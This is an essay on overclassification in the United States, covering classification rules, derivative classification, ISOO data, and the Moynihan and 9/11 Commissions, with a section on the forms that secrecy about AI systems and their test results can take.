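# Overclassification in the United States and what it predicts for secrecy in AI oversight

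## How classification works and what overclassification means

Classification is the system by which the US government keeps national security information secret. An official decides that releasing the information would harm the country and assigns it one of three levels of secrecy. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may then see it. Overclassification is the excessive use of this power, and complaints about it are nearly as old as the system. *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023), testimony to a Senate committee for the Brennan Center for Justice, traces them back to a Defense Department committee that warned in 1956 that overclassification had reached "serious proportions". The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a part of the National Archives that reports to the President on how agencies classify, has also criticized the practice.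 In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the director wrote of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification".

The same problem may be starting with artificial intelligence, where governments and companies are deciding how much to let outsiders learn about the most capable systems and their test results.

### Who may classify, and on what grounds

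Presidents, rather than Congress, have set most of the rules for classification. The current rules are in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama issued in 2009. It reserves original classification, the first decision to classify a piece of information, for the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials the President designates, and those to whom they delegate the power in writing.

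To classify information, an official with that authority must find that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be "able to identify or describe" the damage. The information must also fall into at least one of eight categories, which range from narrow ones, such as programs for safeguarding nuclear materials, to very wide ones, such as foreign relations or "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Finally, the government must own, produce or control the information, or have had someone produce it on its behalf.

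The classification level depends on the harm expected from disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". If officials have significant doubt about whether to classify information, they must not classify it, and if they are in doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition.

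On paper this is a fairly restrained system. Its weak point, as Goitein noted, is that officials must be able to describe the damage but do not have to do so, and ordinarily nobody checks. Nor can anyone enforce the rule about doubt in court, because the order creates no such right. One argument for leaving officials this latitude is that they have to predict what an adversary will do with a detail, and proof of harm would come too late. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of harmless facts that together reveal a sensitive one, so an outsider who sees one innocuous page may not know why it is classified.

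Every original classification decision has an end date. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date or event, the default is 10 years, which the official may extend to 25 if the information is sensitive enough to require it. Information that would identify a human source or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer. Records of permanent historical value are also subject to automatic declassification. They lose their classification at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless the agency obtains an exemption under one of nine categories. In practice, agencies review the pages first, and the process is much slower than its name suggests.

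To read classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level, which the government grants after a background investigation. An official must also decide that the person has a "need to know" the particular material. Some programs add restrictions beyond the three levels. Even so, many people hold clearances. Goitein put the number at more than 4 million, inside and outside government.

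### One fact, many documents

Suppose the Navy is building a sonar. A Navy official with original classification authority decides that an enemy who knew the sonar's maximum range for detecting submarines could stay just outside it. The official classifies the range as Secret, cites the category that covers the capabilities of systems, and sets a declassification date ten years away.

The decision then goes into a classification guide, a manual that lists which facts about a program are classified, at what level and for how long. Suppose an engineer at a contractor writes a test report that mentions the detection range. She looks it up in the guide and marks the paragraph and the report Secret. Marking a new document as classified because it repeats information that is already classified is called derivative classification. It takes no special authority, and the engineer has no say in whether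 the figure deserves protection.

A budget analyst summarizes her report in a memo and adds a fact from another program that has a 25-year declassification date. The order requires the memo to take the longer date. Colleagues forward the memo by email, and each reply includes the classified paragraph. One decision has now produced dozens of classified documents, and nobody after the first official has asked whether the range needed protecting. If that official was wrong, the mistake is in every copy. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) says its inspectors visited an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents and found mostly email replies and forwards.

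All this depends on the guide being precise enough for the engineer to follow without guessing, and many guides are not. Goitein quoted a 2005 State Department guide that told staff to classify information on certain international disputes when its release might "inflame emotions". Staff who follow that instruction are in effect making original classification decisions. In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides and found eight deficient. Some faults were clerical, such as a missing signature, but three guides gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

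### How much the government classifies

The last government-wide count of classification decisions is for fiscal 2017. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for each original decision, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. They had 2,154 classification guides in force. Classification cost the government $18.39 billion that year, much of it for vetting people and securing buildings and computer systems.

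The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) then stopped publishing counts of classification decisions. In its *2018 Report to the President*, its director explained that the office needed "uniform and accurate" ways of collecting data. In the *2019 Report to the President*, he announced an end to "all outdated and ineffective" collections. No replacement count has appeared. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* still gave 2017 as the latest year with figures. ISOO continues to count the officials who hold original classification authority.

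| Fiscal year | Officials with original authority | Original decisions | Derivative decisions (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,215 | 39,240 | 55.2 million |
| 2017 | 1,867 | 58,501 | 49 million |
| 2018 | 1,805 | not published | not published |
| 2019 | 1,716 | not published | not published |
| 2021 | 1,491 | not published | not published |
| 2024 | 1,661 | not published | not published |

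The 2016 row comes from that year's *Report to the President* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). The 2018 and 2019 rows come from the 2019 report, which corrected an earlier figure, and the 2021 row comes from Goitein's testimony. The number of officials with the authority fell for years and has since risen, although ISOO judges that many who now hold it do not need it.

ISOO regarded the old counts of original classification decisions as fairly well tracked, but the counts of derivative decisions as estimates it could hardly verify. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) described even the count of original decisions as a compilation of agency estimates from inconsistent sampling. It also pointed out that a trivial technical detail counted the same as a major policy secret. Still, it thought the long fall in original decisions, from more than 230,000 a year a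 decade earlier, probably reflected a real reduction in secrecy.

That reading needs some care, because a single entry in a classification guide can be used to classify any number of documents. In 2016, original decisions fell to a record low while the estimated number of derivative decisions rose by 5 percent.

### Three kinds of overclassification

Goitein defined overclassification as classifying information that needs no protection, classifying it at too high a level, or keeping it classified after the need has passed. The distinction matters in practice because a strict declassification deadline releases old information but doesn't stop officials from classifying new information unnecessarily or at too high a level.

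One example in her testimony is a cable that a US diplomat sent home in 2006 about a wedding in Dagestan, in southern Russia. One paragraph, marked Confidential, explained that the two families at such weddings usually hold separate receptions on the first day and celebrate together on the later days. Other parts of a cable like this might well deserve protection, since diplomats write candidly about their hosts, but it is hard to see what damage a description of local custom could do.

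The Navy's report "Shark Attacks on Human Beings", from the Second World War, stayed classified until 1958, when a House subcommittee asked whether it needed to be. It covered 69 attacks, 55 of them between 1907 and 1940, and newspapers had already reported at least five of the others. It also contained a 1916 article from the *Brooklyn Museum Quarterly*. Concern about sailors' morale could explain the secrecy during the war, but by 1958 the war had been over for 13 years.

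The FBI's wiretap of Martin Luther King Jr. is the starkest example in the testimony of information classified at too high a level. The Bureau classified information about the wiretap as Top Secret, the level for information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to the nation, although the wiretap was meant to gather material about King's private life that would discredit him. This case is worse than the others because the secrecy also protected officials from scrutiny.

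### How much of it is wrongly classified

Stories like these show that overclassification happens, but they were picked because they are absurd or shocking, so they don't show how common it is. To gauge the rate, people usually rely on estimates by insiders, several of which Goitein collected. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought that only 10 percent of classification served the "legitimate protection of secrets". Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense in the George W. Bush administration, put overclassification at 50 percent in 2004. A Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded in 1970 that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could usefully be cut by "perhaps as much as 90 percent".

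These people knew the system from within, and officials have little obvious motive to exaggerate its failings. But the figures are judgments from experience, and they are estimates of different things. McDaniel was talking about why officials classify. A document can be classified for a bad reason, such as keeping a rival agency out, and still contain something that would do harm if it leaked. Haave was estimating how much classification is excessive, which might include documents marked Top Secret that should only be Secret. The Seitz task force was concerned with technical secrets, which may become outdated faster than diplomatic ones. The percentages therefore can't be converted into one another or meaningfully averaged.

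Measuring overclassification properly would require a random sample of classified documents, reviewers with no stake in the answer, and an agreed test of harm. The test may be the hardest to get. The Knight First Amendment Institute described cases in which the State Department approves a document for release but the CIA insists that it stay secret. If two agencies with full access can disagree about the same page, the share of decisions judged wrong depends partly on who reviews them.

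Formal challenges to classification are a poor sample for estimating how often agencies overclassify. People with access to classified information may dispute its status, and in fiscal 2017 they did so 721 times. Agencies upheld the original decision in 88 percent of cases and overturned it, wholly or partly, in 8 percent, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). But 677 of the challenges came from the Defense Department, while six of the main intelligence agencies together reported three. The success rate also varies widely from year to year. The Federation of American Scientists put it at over 40 percent in 2015 and about 17 percent in 2016. ISOO's inspections do sample documents, but they mostly check for marking errors, and a correctly marked document may still not need to be classified.

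So the evidence supports "a great deal" and does not support any particular percentage.

### The forms secrecy about AI can take

An AI confidentiality designation is any formal decision to withhold information about an AI system or its testing. Classification is one kind, and the others follow different rules.

The government can classify information that it produces or controls. A federal laboratory's findings on how well a model breaks into computer networks would fit easily into the categories for technological matters or for the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. A company's private test results would not qualify unless they came under government control. The United States already uses classification in part of its AI oversight. *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409, under which a classified process sets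 the threshold of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

A control label restricts the handling and release of government information that is not classified, formally called controlled unclassified information (CUI). The label must be based on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. The usual grounds include personal privacy, law enforcement investigations and companies' proprietary data, so an agency could label test data that an AI developer had handed over without finding that its release would harm national security.

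Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency may then withhold information that falls under a listed exemption. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and another exemption protects trade secrets.

In company redaction, a law requires an AI developer to publish or file a document about its systems, and the developer removes passages that it says would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. The company whose conduct the document describes, rather than the government, therefore makes the first decision about what the public may read.

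Safety testing of a single AI model could involve all of these kinds of secrecy. The developer might cut passages from the public version of its evaluation and give a fuller version to an agency. The agency might put a control label on that version and later refuse a FOIA request for it, while the government's own tests of the model might be in a classified annex. Only the annex would come under Executive Order 13526, with its ten-year default and 25-year rule for declassification.

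## The Moynihan Commission, 1994–1997: secrecy as a form of regulation

Because presidents wrote most of the rules on classification, Congress seldom examined how they worked. In 1994 it created a temporary body to do this, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. Congress asked the commission to propose ways to reduce the volume of classified information, so that what remained classified would be better protected, and to examine how the government grants security clearances.

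Several of the 12 members had run parts of the system they were examining. Relyea (1998) records in *Managing Secrecy*, a Congressional Research Service study, that President Clinton appointed four members, including John Deutch, then Director of Central Intelligence. The party leaders in Congress chose two each. Their choices included the vice chairman, Representative Larry Combest of Texas, who later chaired the House intelligence committee, and Martin Faga, a former head of the spy satellite agency. The members did not examine some subjects, including covert action, the intelligence budget and most of the effects of secrecy rules on private companies. In March 1997 the Moynihan Commission published its *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997), with 16 recommendations that all 12 members supported.

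The Moynihan Commission's appendix *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System* lists earlier reviews that had covered much of the same ground. In 1956 a Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge warned that overclassification had reached "serious proportions", and blamed vague standards and a failure to punish it. In 1957 the Wright Commission, the only earlier review that Congress had required by law, described overclassification as itself a danger to national security. A House subcommittee under John Moss observed in 1958 that Defense Department staff risked punishment for classifying too little but not for classifying too much. General Richard Stilwell's commission at the Pentagon found in 1985 that decisions to classify received "little scrutiny", and in 1994 the Joint Security Commission, which reported to the heads of defense and intelligence, called the system's inefficiency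 and cost unacceptable. The reviews broadly agreed that officials had little reason to limit classification and that hardly anyone checked their decisions, but they disagreed about the remedy. Coolidge's committee thought the system "sound in concept" and Stilwell's blamed poor implementation, while a 1970 Defense Department task force wanted "major surgery". In the Moynihan Commission's view, none of the changes that followed had altered the system's basic structure.

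### Rules the public cannot see

The commission began its own explanation with the idea that secrecy is a form of government regulation. In *Secrecy*, the commission's historical appendix, Moynihan drew a rough division between domestic regulation, which mostly governs what citizens may do, and secrecy, which governs what they may know. In both cases, officials have broad powers to make rules and tend to make too many.

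Americans have defenses against ordinary overregulation. Since the 1930s, agencies have published their rules in an official journal, the Federal Register, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets citizens question regulations and challenge them in court. But someone who would benefit from a classified document usually doesn't know that it exists, so Moynihan, in *Chairman's Foreword*, called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation.

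The executive orders on classification are public, so the claim is about how agencies carry them out. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* reported that agencies had thousands of classification guides, many of them classified. No one could say how much information was classified unnecessarily. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) had estimated for more than a decade that between 1 and 10 percent of classified documents did not need to be classified. The Defense Department's inspector general saw no general problem of needless classification there. But in 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees had proposed a system under which about nine-tenths of classified material would no longer qualify. The low estimates came from within the executive branch and the high one from people who wanted different rules. The commission thought that trying to settle on a precise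 figure might be futile.

The comparison with regulation also has a limit, because a secret, unlike a pollution rule, can't be published without defeating its purpose. The commission therefore proposed publishing the procedures for classification and inviting public comment on them, while keeping individual decisions closed.

### Why agencies hold on to secrets

An agency can also trade a secret, which it cannot do with a published rule. In Moynihan's account, government becomes a market in which an agency gives up what it knows only in exchange for something else, perhaps another agency's secret or a part in a decision. "Secrets become organizational assets", he wrote in a 1998 book, quoted in a short review by the Association of Former Intelligence Officers (AFIO, 1999). The market works badly because agencies rarely know what the secrets on offer are worth.

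His main example was VENONA, an Army project that decoded the messages of Soviet intelligence officers and exposed spies inside the American government. The codebreakers read their first message in December 1946. From 1948 they passed material to the FBI, which kept most of it in the director's vault. The CIA learned of the project only in 1952. President Truman apparently never heard about it, and he went on insisting that wartime espionage had been insignificant. The official historians allowed that someone may have briefed him without his grasping its importance. The Soviets, however, had known about the project since 1948, when an American cipher clerk gave it away.

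The Army and the FBI had a reason for withholding the messages from the CIA. The messages showed that Soviet agents had penetrated the CIA's wartime predecessor, and the commission called the Army and FBI's caution appropriate. It is much harder to find a security reason for not telling the President about them.

Trading in secrets doesn't explain the trivial cases, though. The commission found that an intelligence agency had classified as Confidential a memo about a family day, when relatives could visit the office, because the person who signed it worked under cover. Leaving off the name would have solved the problem. Another agency classified the entire agenda of a meeting with the commission because of one word that didn't matter to the discussion. When the commission's staff asked why certain slides were classified, one answer was, "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

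About three million people in government and industry could classify derivatively, and most of them had little training and did not put their names to their decisions. A person who marked a harmless memo Secret bore none of the later cost of storing it, vetting its readers and reviewing it for release. The commission wanted agencies to identify derivative classifiers on the documents they marked and to consider in performance reviews how carefully they classified. Several agencies, including the CIA, already required the names and reported few problems.

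### Protecting secrets by having fewer of them

The commission's third claim was that the government would protect its important secrets better if it had fewer of them. When officials classify too much, they spread the money for guards, vetting and secure computers over papers that don't need it. People who see the Secret stamp on routine papers stop taking it seriously. Senior officials leak classified material to win policy arguments and rarely suffer for it, which makes dangerous leaks harder to tell from harmless ones. Some officials stop writing things down. A Deputy Secretary of State told a Senate committee that this was one reason no document recorded the President's decision not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia.

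Moynihan also questioned the nearly 400,000 Top Secret classifications that agencies reported in 1995, asking whether there could really be that many new secrets whose disclosure would do "exceptionally grave damage". The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because all but 21,871 of these classifications were derivative, meaning they were applied to material that reused already classified information. The number of separate secrets was certainly much smaller.

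Combest signed the report, but in his *Vice Chairman's Foreword* he called openness and security "divergent at best" and thought that if the system had to favor one, it should favor secrecy. He worried most about releasing old files in bulk. A reviewer may see nothing harmful in a single document, but a foreign intelligence service with thousands of them could work out how the United States gathers information and what it most wants to know. Foreign informants might also stop talking if they expected a rush to declassify.

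The commission took such concerns seriously. Its members credited secrecy with protecting Allied codebreaking in the Second World War and the diplomacy before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972. They also noted that officials need some privacy to try out ideas and discard the bad ones. The betrayals by Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, showed that revealing a source's name can get the source killed.

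Combest's objection is strongest against the mass release of intelligence files and much weaker against the commission's main proposal for reducing secrecy, which was to make officials think harder before they classify anything. The family day memo, for example, would not have helped any foreign intelligence service if it had been unclassified from the start and had omitted the signer's name.

### What secrecy cost

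The cost of the classification system was hard to measure. The Moynihan Commission's *Overview* estimated that government and industry together spent more than $5.6 billion on protecting classified information in 1995. The government's share, about $2.7 billion, was based on a survey of federal agencies that left out the CIA because its figures were classified. The other $2.9 billion was an estimate for all contractors based on a sample of 23 companies.

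Earlier estimates varied widely. A 1989 aerospace industry survey, based on 14 large firms, put industry's costs at $13.8 billion, almost five times the later figure. Relyea noted that Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, could attribute only about $350 million of government spending in 1992 directly to classified information, although they added that the government spent billions more on protecting information, people and property. Estimates depend on how shared expenses are counted, such as the salary of a guard who protects classified papers along with everything else in a building. The methods differ too much for the figures to show whether costs were rising or falling.

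The Information Security Oversight Office's later estimates were much higher. The last one it published, $18.39 billion for fiscal 2017, is nearly seven times the $2.7 billion for 1995. But the 1995 figure omitted the CIA and neither figure is adjusted for inflation, so the real growth is uncertain.

The commission thought secrecy also did harm that nobody could measure in dollars, starting with bad decisions. In 1957 a panel of advisers gave President Eisenhower the Top Secret Gaither Report, which warned that the Soviet economy was growing one and a half times as fast as the American one and that Soviet missiles might soon leave American bombers almost defenseless. About 100 people had worked on it, few of them economists. Its contents leaked within weeks and fed a national scare about a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist, but the report itself stayed secret until 1973. In the commission's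 *After the Fall*, Moynihan suggested that publishing the report would have drawn economists into the argument and exposed the weak numbers.

Outside economists might not have helped much. The CIA had made its estimates of Soviet output public by 1959, and most academic economists also failed to see the Soviet economy stagnate. Moynihan conceded that secrecy "is not to be overblamed here". But the government kept the statistical basis of the estimates secret, which made them harder to check and, he thought, more convincing to presidents. As late as 1990, the intelligence agencies put the Soviet economy at 52 percent of the size of the American one, while the President's chief economist thought it was about a third.

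Information can also lose influence because it is not secret. In the spring of 1960 a researcher, Lloyd Free, surveyed 1,000 Cubans and concluded that they were unlikely to turn against Fidel Castro. He published the results, and government agencies received them. A year later the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which was meant to set off a popular revolt but did not. Moynihan suspected that a classified survey would have had more influence. That is speculation, since the planners may have ignored the survey because they disliked its conclusion.

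Secrecy also damaged public trust. The share of Americans who accepted that Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone in killing President Kennedy fell from 36 percent in 1966 to 18 percent in 1978. Moynihan attributed such suspicion to decades of conspiracies, real and imagined, most of them hidden by secrecy. But between the two polls, the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal gave people plenty of other reasons to distrust the government.

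### The case for a law, and the case against

The commission's main remedy was a statute to govern classification. Presidents had issued six executive orders on the subject since 1951, usually after the White House changed parties, and officials who disliked one could wait for the next. Agencies had not fully carried out President Carter's declassification rules when President Reagan weakened them. Reagan's order let officials use a marking that set no date for declassification, and by 1992 they were putting it on 95 percent of newly classified documents, according to the commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*. President Clinton abolished the marking in 1995. More than a year later, the commission's staff looked at about 100 documents at the National Security Agency and found that nearly every intelligence report among them still carried it.

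Many officials told the Moynihan Commission that they would be more likely to follow rules that had the force of law. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* says that a statute would not change habits overnight but would give officials "grounds for saying No".

The proposed law would have required officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosing information against the need to protect it. Suppose a report on pollution around a weapons plant also reveals a minor detail about the plant's output. An official who considers only the possible damage from disclosure can classify the report, but one who must also consider the benefit to people who drink the local water might release it without the detail.

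Classification would have lapsed after 10 years unless the agency certified, based on a current risk assessment, that the information still needed protection. To keep information classified beyond 30 years, the agency would have had to show that its release would harm a person or an ongoing government activity. A national declassification center in the National Archives would have coordinated the work across agencies. The President would have kept the power to decide which categories of information officials could classify.

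In May 1997 the four members of Congress who had sat on the commission introduced these ideas in identical House and Senate bills, as the Government Secrecy Act. The leaders of both parties in the Senate announced their support the following March. In June 1998 a Senate committee approved a rewritten version, which kept the balancing test and replaced the 10- and 30-year limits with reviews at 10 and 25 years. The new version also barred courts from reviewing agencies' decisions. By July the bill was awaiting a vote by the full Senate, but it never became law.

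Some opponents of such a law argued that the Constitution gives the President control of military and diplomatic secrets and that Congress may not interfere. The Supreme Court had given them some support in 1988, when it traced the power to classify primarily to the President's role as Commander in Chief. But Congress had already passed laws on nuclear secrets and on intelligence sources, and presidents had operated under them for decades. These precedents make it hard to argue that Congress has no role, though they don't settle how far it can restrict a President.

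The practical objections were harder to answer. Relyea pointed out that the original bill defined national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", so broadly that officials could have gone on classifying much as before. Combest had warned that Congress might dilute any statute until it did little except create the illusion of reform. The committee's rewrite partly supports his warning. Without the courts, the balancing test would have depended on executive branch officials, although the committee did add a review board and a stronger oversight office.

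A law can also entrench secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it. Energy Department officials told the commission that the act was the basis for 80 to 90 percent of their department's classification decisions. The commission concluded that only Congress could meaningfully change that system.

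### What became of the recommendations

In July 1995, before the commission had finished its work, the National Security Agency began releasing the VENONA messages, and Moynihan credited the commission with encouraging it to do so. But Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, told Congress that most of the commission's main recommendations had never been carried out, starting with the statute. Blanton's organization, the National Security Archive, is a private group that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

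The balancing test did not return either. President Carter's 1978 order was the only one up to 1997 to include such a test. Under the current order, officials deciding whether to classify something still consider only the damage disclosure might do.

Time limits are set by executive order, so a President can change them without Congress. The current 25-year rule for historical records, which dates from Clinton's 1995 order, is nominally stricter than the 30 years the commission proposed. But the order does not require the new decision at 10 years that the commission wanted. If an official sets a 25-year term on the first day, nobody has to reconsider at year 10 whether the risk remains.

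President Obama created the declassification center in 2009, inside the National Archives as the commission had wanted, and told agencies to stop sending most old records around for repeated reviews. The National Security Archive's *Government Declassification Watchdog* (2015) was still calling for an end to those reviews more than five years later. The National Security Archive (2015) also objected to the center's "pass/fail" method, in which reviewers release or withhold material whole instead of cutting out the sensitive words. Some of the center's weakness was in the commission's original proposal, which left agencies in control of what to declassify and let their heads decline to hand over highly sensitive material.

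## The 9/11 Commission, 2004: secrecy as a barrier between agencies

The Moynihan Commission's main example of agencies hiding what they knew from one another, VENONA, was half a century old. The attacks of September 11, 2001 provided a new one. In late 2002 Congress and President George W. Bush set up the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (the 9/11 Commission) to find out how 19 hijackers were able to kill nearly 3,000 people. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, chaired the commission. All ten members, five from each party, endorsed its July 2004 report.

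### Penalties for sharing, none for withholding

In *How to Do It?*, the last chapter of its report, the 9/11 Commission called resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on every source. It put much of the blame on the "need to know" rule, which requires officials to predict who will need a piece of information. Predicting this was feasible in the Cold War, when each agency tracked its own Soviet targets and sent the others finished reports. The rule works badly when the clue is a traveler's name that only someone who has read another agency's files would recognize.

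The members also thought that security rules "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation". Compartmentation means restricting information to approved people, even among those with the right clearance. Officials risk prosecution, a lawsuit or discipline for sharing too much but nothing for sharing too little, and they get few rewards for sharing. Like the Moynihan Commission, the members noted that nobody has to "pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information". They did not try to measure how much was overclassified. Kean told reporters that half the classified documents he had reviewed did not need to be classified, according to OODA Loop (2004), a security news digest.

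A month later, William Leonard, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), told a story at a House hearing that shows how strong these incentives were (House Committee on Government Reform, *Too Many Secrets*, 2005). In 2003 President Bush had changed the classification order to let officials share classified information with people who lacked clearances when lives were in imminent danger. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, a senior official gave some business leaders classified details so that they could protect themselves. The official later asked Leonard whether he would have trouble at his next polygraph test. The new rule covered what he had done, but he did not know about it and had relied on the confidence that came with his rank.

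### What the agencies knew about two hijackers

Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar were among the five men who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. The CIA had known about both for more than 18 months. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives a detailed account of who knew what.

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, learned that several members of an "operational cadre" linked to al-Qaeda were about to travel to Malaysia. It reported three first names, Nawaf, Khalid and Salem, to the CIA and the FBI. The NSA's database held information that would have identified Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but nobody asked the agency to look.

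The CIA worked out that Khalid was Khalid al-Mihdhar. In early January 2000, as he traveled to Malaysia, it obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit read the cables about it and began drafting a report to tell the FBI about the visa and that Mihdhar had named New York as his destination. That afternoon, a CIA desk officer added a note to the draft asking him to "hold off," on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief.

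About three hours later, the same desk officer cabled CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. Investigators found nothing to confirm this. Eight days after writing the draft, the agent emailed the deputy chief to ask whether it was "a no go". The CIA could not find a reply, and the report never went out. Everyone involved, including the agent, said they remembered nothing about it, so the reason for the hold is unknown. The inspector general had no authority over the CIA and relied on it for documents. The investigators learned of the draft only in February 2004, when they noticed its title on a list.

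In March 2000 CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. Nobody told the FBI or put him on a US watchlist. The agencies did not discover until August 2001 that Mihdhar had been on the same flight. The two men moved to San Diego and rented rooms in the home of an FBI informant, but the bureau did not learn this until after the attacks.

In October 2000 suicide bombers killed 17 sailors on the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen. The following January an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI identified a man known as Khallad, the suspected mastermind of the bombing, in surveillance photographs from the Malaysia meetings. This connected Mihdhar's associates to a major FBI murder investigation. But the CIA recorded the identification only in an internal cable, and the FBI agents on the *Cole* case did not hear of it.

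On June 11, 2001, an analyst from FBI headquarters showed those agents three of the photographs and gave them Mihdhar's name. They pressed her for more. She had found the NSA's reports on Mihdhar in a shared database, but could not give them to criminal investigators without the NSA's permission. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the visa, and a CIA analyst who was there said later that he had no authority to share his agency's information.

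Mihdhar, who had left the United States in June 2000, returned on July 4, 2001. On August 21 an FBI employee on loan to the CIA, assigned to review the Malaysia files in her spare time, found the cable about Hazmi's flight. She checked travel records, learned that Mihdhar was probably still in the country, and told FBI headquarters the next day. The State Department put both men on its watchlist on August 24. The FBI's New York office gave the search to one agent, who had never run an intelligence investigation. He began on September 4. On September 10 he drafted a request for the Los Angeles office to check hotel and airline records, and the request went out the next day.

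### How much of this was overclassification

| Fact | Who had it first | When it reached the FBI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar's US visa | CIA, January 2000 | August 2001 | A hold on the draft report, for unknown reasons |
| Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | CIA, March 2000 | August 2001 | Nobody passed it on |
| Khallad's presence in the photographs | CIA, January 2001 | August 2001 | The CIA left it out of its reports to other agencies |
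| Mihdhar's link to a suspected al-Qaeda facility | NSA, around the end of 1999 | Almost at once, but not in a form the *Cole* agents could use | Nobody asked the NSA for permission until August 27, 2001 |

The dates are those of the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, while the last column is an interpretation of its evidence.

Overclassification explains very little here. The CIA had good reason to classify the fact that it had a copy of Mihdhar's passport, because he would have known that someone was watching him if he had found out. Classification also did not keep the fact from everyone at the FBI. Four FBI employees were working in the Bin Laden unit in January 2000, and each read some of the cables about the visa. The unit also routinely passed secrets to the FBI. It sent out more than 1,000 reports between July 1999 and the attacks, most of them to the bureau.

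The agencies' control over their own information mattered more. The FBI employees could read CIA cables but needed approval from a supervisor in the unit to pass on the contents. One argument for such rules is that the agency that recruited an informant or broke a code can best judge how much harm a leak would do. But whoever stopped the visa report did not have to record a reason or tell the FBI that the report existed. The NSA's restriction was easy to get past. The headquarters analyst requested permission 11 weeks after the June meeting, and the NSA granted it within about a day.

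The legal "wall" between intelligence and criminal cases was a separate barrier. Courts allowed special intelligence wiretaps only if their main purpose was to gather intelligence, so from 1995 the Justice Department restricted what agents on intelligence cases could tell those on criminal ones. FBI staff applied the restrictions more widely than the rules required. The wall can't explain why the visa information stayed at the CIA for 19 months, because the draft report was addressed to the FBI's own Bin Laden specialists. But it did hamper the search in August 2001, when headquarters refused an experienced *Cole* investigator's request to take part. He replied by email that "someday someone will die". With his squad's help, the FBI would have had more people looking for Mihdhar for about two weeks, which may or may not have been enough.

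Incompatible systems made mistakes harder to catch. The computers that FBI agents in New York normally used held nothing classified above Secret, so a CIA officer stationed there printed out material and left it in a secure room. He expected the agents to check the room, while they were waiting for him to tell them when something arrived. In January 2000, a CIA officer described the Malaysia meetings to FBI headquarters in person, apparently without mentioning the visa. The FBI recorded what he said in briefing papers for its director, which field agents could not search.

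Poor judgment and weak management were the main causes. The CIA later accepted that it should have put both men on a watchlist, which it could have done without revealing how it had found them. The FBI had never defined the duties of its employees at the CIA, and none of them thought it was their job to watch for information the FBI needed. Even after the FBI had most of the facts, it treated the search as routine.

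The 9/11 Commission similarly thought that "information sharing" described a symptom, and that the underlying problem in cases like this was that nobody was in charge. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) concluded that no "silver bullet" would have let the agencies predict or prevent the attacks, although officers who could see all the information might have made better sense of the warnings in 2001. The Hazmi and Mihdhar case is therefore good evidence against compartmentation but rather poor evidence against overclassification. The incentives the commission described connect the two problems, because they make withholding the safe choice both for an official marking a document and for one deciding whether to forward it.

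### Secrecy that weakens security

The hearing in August 2004 provided more direct evidence that overclassification can harm security. Representative Christopher Shays, the Connecticut Republican who chaired it, recalled that an inspector general came to him in 1991 about a classified study, which had found that about 40 percent of the military's chemical masks leaked. The Army disputed the finding, and the argument went on for six years while the troops wearing the masks knew nothing about it. The study would have been useful to an enemy with chemical weapons, but classifying it also kept the information from the people in danger and removed much of the public pressure to replace the masks.

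Shays also quoted the Information Security Oversight Office's latest annual report, which made the same point as the Moynihan Commission, that needless secrets put the important ones at risk. Leonard, whose office had written the report, testified that some agencies did not know how much they classified or whether the amount was rising.

Shays then asked the four witnesses whether overclassification was closer to 10 percent or 90 percent. Carol Haave of the Defense Department first said she didn't know. When he pressed her, she said, "How about if I say 50/50?" This is the 50 percent estimate that Goitein cited, and it looks much more like an improvised answer than a measurement.

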